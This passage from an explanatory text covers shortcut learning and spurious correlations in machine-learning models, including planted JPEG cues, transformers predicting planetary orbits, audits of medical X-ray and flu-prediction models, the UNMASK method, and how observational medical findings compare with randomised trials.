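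Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders had become sensitive to such traces. In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested whether the cause was a correlation in the training data. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 photo categories in ImageNet. They then saved a chosen share of the photos with their category's setting and the rest with random settings.

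When the share was zero, the trained network's output contained almost no information about compression. As the share rose, it contained more, and accuracy on the original test photos eventually fell. But accuracy rose on test photos with the same planted correlation, so a developer who relied on held-out data from the same source would have seen an improvement. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although nobody had tied these to the categories.

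### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

A shortcut experiment tests whether a model relies on one particular feature. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether a model that predicts well has learned the law that generated its data. Their example comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them. His law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

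The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets whose orbits resembled those of known planets around other stars. The simulations included the star's pull on the planets but not the planets' pull on each other. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn the positions into tokens, the discrete symbols that language models process, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide.

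They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A high figure was to be expected because a planet moves little in a week, so they also compared the model with a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. For predictions one step ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

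### The inductive bias probe

A model could make such predictions in many ways, as work on underspecification would suggest. To find out what this model had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised a test called the inductive bias probe. A small dataset is compatible with many different predictions about new cases, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to make some of those predictions rather than others.

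Under Newton's laws, the motion of a solar system depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A model that represents orbits by their state should therefore need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on the state. It should also give similar values to orbits in similar states. The probe checks this in five steps:

1. Invent 100 new quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, and calculate each one for 100 example sequences.
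2. Fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the transformer on each of these small datasets.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same held-out orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. If it had generalised from the state, it would have made similar predictions for pairs of orbits that the oracle treats alike.

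The researchers also tried a version of the probe on the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but did poorly on the probe. When they fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with misplaced pieces but exactly the right legal moves. Predicting moves had not required it to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

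A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. In the same study, training on game records raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at telling which player had more pieces.

### The recovered force laws

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned Newton's law. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of one-planet systems. Then they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the transformer's predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

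| Source of the numbers | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The same search recovered the law from an oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search was capable of finding it.

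The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that it follows no simple law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, which is a single function of its input. If no short formula describes that function, the search will fit chance features of each sample and return a different formula each time.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because only the oracle received the masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so the path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. Since the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, even someone who knew Newton's laws could not calculate the force from these trajectories alone.

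Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by adding two true force values from each test system to the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression again found a wrong law, in which the force shrank exponentially with distance. Missing information about the masses therefore does not seem to be the only cause of the failure.

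In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, but were not told that the values were forces. They mostly did badly at filling in the remaining values. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

### The reply: from ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to two design choices: the 7,000 bins and the long history of positions that the transformer could use.

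A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, which is random when training begins. Two neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the model has to learn the order of the bins from data. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer from the original study and found that the best weighted sum of each bin's numbers accounted for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true coordinates. When they plotted a circular orbit using these sums, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

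They argue that a model without an accurate map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity. This claim may be too strong, because the model's forecasts were very accurate and it might store positions in a more complicated form. But the bins clearly made learning harder. In simpler experiments on a single oscillating coordinate, their fitted formula implies that with twice as many bins, it takes about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

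They made three changes to the training:

- **Continuous coordinates.** The model received and predicted positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so nearby points were similar from the start.
- **Noisy history.** A model that builds a long forecast on its own earlier predictions accumulates errors, and with continuous coordinates the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to correct such errors.
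- **Short context.** They varied the number of past positions that the model could use, from 100 down to 2.

They chose two because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δt, the law gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term, which contains the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass), bends the path towards the sun. Limiting a model to two positions therefore strongly favours calculating the acceleration, whereas a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

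Liu and colleagues then used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values, fitted to match a chosen quantity. The table gives the approximate share of variation that the best probes explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The long-context model represented the ellipse almost perfectly, and the short-context model did the same for the force. The long-context model also forecast more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

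This result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent forces from trajectories. But it also supports the claim that a model can predict well without learning the true mechanism. A developer who chose between these models by their error on held-out orbits would have picked the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

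People had to choose a restriction to get the force-based model. According to the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, such restrictions need not contain much knowledge of the law to be learned. That seems fair for continuous coordinates and noise, which would suit many physical problems. It is less convincing for limiting the context to two positions, which the researchers did because they already knew what kind of equation Newton's law is.

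Their task was also easier than the original one. In their simulations every star had the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a model would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls. Linear probes also show only that a network contains information about a quantity. The inductive bias probe was meant to test whether the network would use that information on a new task.

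The difference between the two models should matter most under intervention. Kepler's ellipse is a reliable pattern as long as a planet orbits one star undisturbed. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to work better in unfamiliar situations like this, though they present this as speculation and did not test it.

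### Physics models under 25 conditions

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in unfamiliar conditions. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The physics versions forecast how a pattern such as a wave or a swirling fluid will change over time. Its benchmark covers five model designs and simulations of eight equations. Each model receives five frames of a simulation and predicts the next ten.

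Chu and colleagues varied the complexity of the starting pattern and the time between frames. Five levels of each gave 25 test conditions, including three used in training. They also varied model size, training mixture and forecast length, for a total of 60,000 measurements. The same equation governed all 25 conditions, so a model that had learned it should have handled a new frame interval, provided it could infer the interval from the five frames.

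When the frame interval lay outside the training range, the median error was 1.9 times as high as under familiar conditions. When only the starting pattern lay outside the range, it was 1.3 times as high. The mean increase for unfamiliar intervals was 4.8 times, because the error rose far more for some equations than for others. For waves, it was around nine times as high. Harder forecasts do not fully explain the increase for waves, because the error rose about as much when the frames were closer together than in training, even though less changes between such frames.

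More complex training data helped only a little. Compared with a simpler mixture of the same size, it reduced the average error from 0.240 to 0.224 under familiar conditions and from 0.436 to 0.424 at unfamiliar frame intervals. However, the mean ratio of error at unfamiliar intervals to error under familiar conditions rose from 4.3 to 5.0.

Pretraining, the initial training on broad data, also gave mixed results. In 15 of the 40 combinations of model design and equation, a pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch. The largest model was the best of three sizes in 23 of the 40 combinations, but a quarter of the medium and large models did worse than the small one.

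These results show that the models depend on features of their training conditions, but not which features, because the benchmark has no deliberately planted shortcut to look for.

### Planted and natural shortcuts

Researchers who plant a shortcut usually make it strong and simple so that its effect is easy to detect, but natural shortcuts may be much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues found an association of 0.047 between JPEG settings and categories in the original ImageNet, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). The correlations they planted went up to 1, and the weak ones caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

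They also measured how much compression affected a network trained on the unaltered photos, which normally scored 78.2%. They compared its accuracy under two arrangements of JPEG settings. In the most helpful one, each test photo shared its setting only with photos of the same category. In the most misleading one, it shared its setting only with photos of other categories. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points, compared with a drop of 70 points for the coloured digits. Planted shortcuts can therefore show that a network will use a strong and easy cue, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a typical natural cue does.

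Natural correlations can still matter. The same team studied captioned photos from the web, where camera settings vary with the subject. For example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team drew three sets of 6.4 million photos, in which the association between settings and subjects was natural, stronger or weaker, and trained a network on each. The network trained on the weaker association recognised objects best and was generally the least affected by camera and compression traces. The one trained on the stronger association did worst on both counts.

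## Audits of models trained on real data

Auditing a model means finding out what its predictions depend on. Researchers can audit a model trained on hospital records or web searches even though they have no known truth to compare it with. They can read its formula, test it on data from another source, look at which parts of an input affect the output, or edit the input and see whether the output changes.

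### Reading the formula: pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. Another model was a list of readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

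In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it had learned from the same records and they could not see what other patterns of this kind it contained.

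Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied the problem again, using data on 14,199 patients with 46 inputs. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can see how each one changes the predicted risk. It was about as accurate as the neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, and it also predicted low risk for asthma patients. But a doctor could find the asthma term in this model and delete or redraw it.

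Held-out accuracy cannot show whether this repair works, because the held-out asthma patients also received intensive care. A corrected model would overestimate their risk of death and probably score slightly worse. Leaving asthma out of the inputs from the start might not help. The model could learn the same pattern from a related input, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice.

### Testing at a new site: hospital X-rays

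Most modern models have too many parameters to read, so the simplest way to audit one is to test it on data from another source, where a shortcut may no longer work. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

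They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from the NIH or from both, and measured the AUC on new patients at each site:

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

When the researchers mixed the test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931. This is much higher than its AUC at either hospital alone, because the hospitals had different pneumonia rates. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it did. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the program orders them correctly about 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both come from the same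 hospital and the program orders them at random, so it is right in half of those cases. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. On the actual test set, ranking by hospital alone gave 0.861.

A network could easily do the same, because the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. They then divided the image into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each one indicated that the X-ray came from the NIH. Many regions did, and the markers technicians use to show left and right were especially influential.

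This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model did so. To test that, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network's score rose on the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers had changed only the division of cases, so this is good evidence that the network used the difference in rates.

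The model trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than either model trained on one hospital, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 there doesn't mean that combining the hospitals' data made it worse. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's score there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The combined training inflated the score on the mixed test set, which a developer could have discovered without a third hospital by scoring the two training hospitals separately.

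A model can also score lower at a new site for reasons other than a shortcut. In this study, people labelled the Indiana X-rays after reading the radiologists' reports, while software extracted the labels from the reports at the other two sites, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing everywhere. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a covid-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The second set ended almost a year after the first, and both the disease and the patients could have changed in that time.

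### Testing at a later time: Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends passed a held-out test but failed a few years later. Official figures on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness took a week or two to appear, whereas search data were available within a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, compared 50 million common search queries with the official figures and built the model from the 45 that tracked them best. On held-out weeks from 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

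*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined the later performance of Google's flu model. The model missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google revised it. The revised model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were at times more than double the official figures.

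With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to fit, some queries were bound to match by chance, but chance alone does not explain the failure, because the chosen queries also matched the held-out weeks. Seasonal correlation was a more persistent problem. Google's engineers had to remove queries about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter, when flu is also common. Less obvious winter queries could have stayed in, and a test on another ordinary winter would not have exposed them. Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches. These suggestions may have led healthy people to search for flu treatments.

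"The Parable of Google Flu" compared Google's flu model with a simple baseline that projected forward from official figures a few weeks old. The baseline's average error was 0.311 percentage points, and the Google model's was 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information. If Google had compared its model with this baseline from the start, it would have seen how little of the model's apparent accuracy depended on searches.

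### When a new site shares the shortcut: covid-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups reported models that detected covid-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Because hospitals had just begun to see the disease, the groups often took X-rays of covid-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Anything that differed between the sources could predict the label. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most of the published papers took their X-rays of people without covid-19 from a collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the covid-19 patients were adults, a model could do well by telling adults from children.

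DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that AI systems for detecting covid-19 in X-rays looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. To see why, they used two further kinds of audit. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the output, often highlighted markers and annotations near the edge of the X-ray instead of the lungs. They also trained generative networks to turn an X-ray without covid-19 into one that looked positive, and the reverse. The changes these networks make suggest what distinguishes the two groups in the data, such as a cloudy lung or the style of a letter in the corner.

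DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good performance at a new hospital does not prove that a model uses medical signs, because the same shortcut may work there. Testing at a new site can reveal only shortcuts that the two sites do not share. Suppose both hospitals use a portable machine to X-ray their sickest patients in bed. A model that relies on recognising portable X-rays will do well at both hospitals but fail at a clinic that uses one machine for everyone.

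### Reading which inputs drive the output: diffraction and astronomy

A saliency map can reveal a shortcut that no available test set would expose. An auditor makes one by running the model on an image, calculating how much the output would change if each pixel or region changed slightly, and colouring the image accordingly. A person then judges whether the highlighted parts should affect the output.

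In a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University used this method on two neural networks that performed almost equally well in ordinary tests. They had trained the networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. When X-rays pass through a metal, its crystals scatter them into rings and spots called Bragg reflections, whose positions and brightness reveal the crystal structure. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks were first trained on everyday photos, and one was also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the same 250 real patterns.

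The two networks were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but saliency maps and robustness tests showed that the one trained without simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections. This is an example of underspecification in laboratory data, because the 250 patterns allowed both solutions and the earlier training determined which one each network found. Noise can predict composition if, for example, the samples with more of one crystal form were measured on a different day, and a random held-out split would not reveal this.

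Simulation probably helped because the researchers controlled what the patterns contained. In *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator to generate diffraction patterns for this alloy. The noise of a particular detector on a particular day would not predict composition in simulated data, so a network could not learn to rely on it.

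The result also affects how to interpret earlier successes. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V Using Computer Vision* reports a network trained on 3,008 patterns of the same alloy. On 1,100 patterns from a separate experiment, its estimates of one form's share of the volume differed from conventional estimates by an average of 0.016. A separate experiment is a stronger test than a random split, but the error alone does not show which part of the pattern the network used.

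Saliency maps can also be reassuring. *Deep learning with reflection high-energy electron diffraction images to predict cation ratio* (2025) describes a network that estimates a thin film's strontium content from the way electrons scatter off its surface. The saliency maps showed that the network gave large weight to the bright diffraction streaks and little to the background. The researchers then used the maps to choose image features to measure by hand, and found several that correlated strongly with the strontium content. These measurements matter because they turn an impression from a coloured picture into a claim that others can check.

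In astronomy, spurious patterns often come from the telescope. Foundation models for astronomy learn to summarise images of the sky as lists of numbers, usually without labels. Astronomers can then search for anomalies, objects whose numbers are unlike the rest, in the hope of finding something new. But an image depends on both the object and the instrument, so a rare detector fault can stand out as much as a rare galaxy. In an August 2026 talk, *Causally-Motivated Foundation Models*, Muthukrishna, Mercader-Perez and colleagues reported that the anomalies from standard models were often instrument effects, and gave the top 25 anomalies from AION, a leading model, as an example.

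They presented these 25 images to show the advantages of their own method, so the example does not establish how often the problem occurs. Their method also suggests a useful audit, which is to compare images of one object from different instruments with images of different objects from one instrument. If a model's summaries differ more between telescopes than between galaxies, there is reason to doubt the anomalies it finds.

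A model can be biased even when its saliency maps look sensible. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* summarises work by Bassi and Attux, who used one network to pick out the lungs and a second to diagnose covid-19. The maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet the experiments still showed bias from the databases. A map shows only where a model gets its information, and the lungs can differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to disease, such as brightness or the patients' age.

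### Removing or editing the suspect feature

Editing the input gives more direct evidence, because it is an intervention on the model. The auditor changes one feature, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and runs the model again. If the output stays the same across many examples, the model probably does not depend on that feature.

*Learning the Crystal Structure Genome for Property Classification* (2021) studies networks that predict the properties of crystals from diffraction patterns. It removes information from the patterns in stages to find out what each network uses. One stage randomly rescales each pattern, which hides the absolute brightness of the points but preserves their relative brightness. Absolute brightness depends on the chemical elements present. A further stage leaves only the positions of the points and which of them are symmetric. The results suggest that the network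 that separated metals from insulators relied mostly on symmetry, whereas those that predicted elasticity relied more on absolute brightness. Neither is an obvious shortcut, and a physicist has to decide whether the networks should rely on them.

Edits can mislead if they produce inputs unlike anything in training. A black rectangle over a marker on an X-ray may change the prediction because the marker mattered, or because the training images contained no black rectangles. Auditors can check which by covering an irrelevant area of the same size. With text, they can rewrite the sentence so that it still reads naturally.

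### Automated search with UNMASK

All the audits so far started when a person suspected a problem or noticed something odd. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to automate this step. Their main test uses MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the pairs had habits, such as putting "not" or "never" in the second sentence to create a contradiction, so a model can often guess the answer without comparing meanings.

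UNMASK works in five steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that should not decide the answer. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any example. On MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after UNMASK removed duplicates and faulty programs.
2. **Test the data.** UNMASK checks whether each pattern is associated with a label, controls the false discovery rate, and repeats the test on held-out examples. It keeps the ten best patterns.
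3. **Screen the model.** It looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the usual one. A model that relies on the pattern will still predict the usual label too often.
4. **Edit the examples.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program from step 1 confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Failed edits go back with comments for another try.
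5. **Measure the change.** UNMASK counts the pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the model's probability for the usual label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

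| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT only |
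| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. BERT scored roughly 84% on ordinary MNLI examples but only about 52% on HANS, a test in which shared words no longer indicate entailment and guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS. Retraining can reduce this reliance, but the results vary by method and task.

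A strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row, but that row is weak evidence for the claim. Removing its pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing the pattern in the row above, which did count as exploited. The last pattern therefore presumably failed the significance test. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect a real effect.

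A second test used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but its accuracy was 59.0% on the worst of the 16 sets the researchers made by splitting the comments by label and group mentioned. UNMASK found this problem without a list of groups to check. Six of its ten patterns involved words for religions, races or sexual orientations, and removing such patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. The top ten results of a simpler search for words that correlate with toxicity were all insults.

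But UNMASK missed men and women, two of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because the edits usually removed several patterns at once, and a comment that mentions a group may also contain an insult. The researchers therefore treat each figure as an upper limit.

Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at 67 points. Calling this a spurious correlation is odd, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK can show that a model depends on a word, but a person has to decide whether the model should depend on it.

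The researchers also tested film reviews, where they expected to find no shortcuts because words like "terrible" are real evidence of a review's sentiment. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as exploited. The model may still rely on "terrible", because GPT-4o has to keep the review negative when editing it and can replace the word with "dreadful". A model that relies entirely on such words would then give the same answer. The test detects reliance on a pattern only if the edit does not introduce an equivalent one.

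Edits can also fail to keep the correct label, as 6 of the 100 accepted edits the researchers checked did. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short true-or-false program, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. In a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, it found that length and formatting often predicted the preferred or rejected answer. The researchers did not run the later steps on this collection, so the finding is about the data, not about any reward model.

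### What audits cannot show

An audit may find nothing because the auditors looked in the wrong place. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition. People noticed the asthma rule because one of the models happened to be readable and a doctor would know that asthma is dangerous. If the records had contained an equally misleading pattern in an obscure blood test, the doctors might have accepted it as a discovery.

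Looking inside a network does not remove this difficulty. Lee and colleagues describe a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One of the model's internal units is active whenever it chooses a masculine word. The unit might represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "man", which would not. To tell which, an auditor needs sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs, because the training data contains neither. Lee and colleagues also point out that changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours at once, and may affect similar inputs differently. They argue that an explanation should count as evidence only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong and other researchers can reproduce it.

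The published cases also do not show how common shortcuts are. Researchers tend to audit models they already suspect, and a model that uses the right signal makes a less interesting paper, so the literature is subject to selection bias. Zech and colleagues found significantly lower performance at a new site in three of five comparisons, but all five involved one disease and the same three hospital systems. The figure of nine patterns out of ten for BERT is no better an estimate, because UNMASK had chosen those ten for their strong association with the labels. To measure a base rate, researchers would have to draw models at random from those in use, audit them all by the same procedure and publish every result.

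## Data-mined findings compared with randomised trials

An audit can show that a model relies on a pattern, but not what would happen if people acted on the pattern. For some questions in medicine and advertising, researchers have both an estimate from existing records and the result of a randomised trial. Comparing the two shows how far the estimate was from the effect of intervening.

### Why randomisation removes confounding

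In a randomised trial, who gets the drug depends only on a coin toss or its electronic equivalent. Nothing about a patient can affect the toss, so there can be no confounder, not even one that nobody has measured or thought of.

Chance can still make the groups unequal. If half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, the share of severe cases in the two groups will typically differ by about three percentage points. With 100,000 patients, the typical difference falls to 0.3 points. Unlike confounding, this imbalance shrinks as the number of patients grows.

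Randomisation ensures a fair comparison only between the groups as originally assigned. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart-disease trial, men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills had a five-year death rate of 15%, compared with 28% for men who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Adjusting for 40 recorded characteristics narrowed the gap only to 16% and 26%. Trials therefore usually count every patient in their assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment.

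### Fifty-two claims

In 2011, the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr collected medical claims from observational studies that randomised trials had later tested. They found 52 such claims in 12 articles from prominent journals. The trials confirmed none of them in the direction claimed, and found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction for five (Young and Miller, 2014, *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*).

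If none of the treatments had any effect, a 5% significance test would give about 1.3 significant results out of 52 in the opposite direction. There were five, so some of the treatments were probably harmful. But the same trial often tested several claims, so the results are not independent.

Young and Miller put much of the blame on analysts' freedom to choose. With ten possible variables to adjust for, there are 1,024 combinations, and readers usually see only the chosen one. But these choices cannot be the whole explanation, because a confounder can produce a tiny p-value as easily as a real effect can. Young and Miller also cite a 2005 review of highly cited medical papers, in which later research confirmed 19 of 28 claims from trials but only one of six from observational studies. Five of those six had reported p-values between 0.0001 and 0.015, and trials confirmed none of the five.

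In *Results of Observational Studies*, Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014) compared findings from the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed a large group of American nurses since 1976, with trial results. Trials had tested 19 of the study's reported associations with breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis, and no more than a quarter of the trial results agreed with the study's findings.

### Hormone replacement therapy

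Women first took oestrogen to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. Taubes (2007) recounts in the *New York Times* that from the late 1960s it became a long-term remedy for the chronic health problems of ageing. Doctors came to believe that hormones cut the risk of heart attack by about half. According to Goldacre (2011), in *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong*, this belief rested on a large observational study and a small trial that measured only blood markers.

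The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. It stopped this trial early, in 2002. The hormones had apparently raised the rate of new coronary heart disease cases by 29% compared with placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.29), and the treated women also had more strokes and breast cancers. A separate trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on heart disease.

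Confounding is part of the explanation, because women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier than those who did not. Timing also mattered. The Women's Health Initiative included both a trial and an observational study of women who had made their own decisions about hormones, and *Observational studies, clinical trials, and the women's health initiative* (Prentice, 2007) compares the two. In the trial, the extra heart disease was concentrated in the first years of treatment. Most hormone users in the observational study had already been taking hormones for years when they enrolled, so the study missed many women who had stopped or died after an early heart attack. When Prentice's team allowed for time since starting as well as for confounders, the two estimates for heart disease were similar, though a difference remained for stroke.

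In 2008, Miguel Hernán and other epidemiologists reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials. They compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.96 over the whole follow-up and 1.42 in the first two years. The original analysis had appeared to show that hormones halved the risk because it compared the wrong groups of women.

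### Imitating trials with insurance records

Epidemiologists now call this approach target trial emulation. The analyst first describes the trial that would answer the question, including who could enroll, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start. The analyst then applies the same rules to existing records and adjusts for confounders. This avoids errors such as immortal time bias. For example, if "treated" means having filled ten prescriptions, every treated patient must have lived long enough to fill them, so even a useless drug will seem to prolong life.

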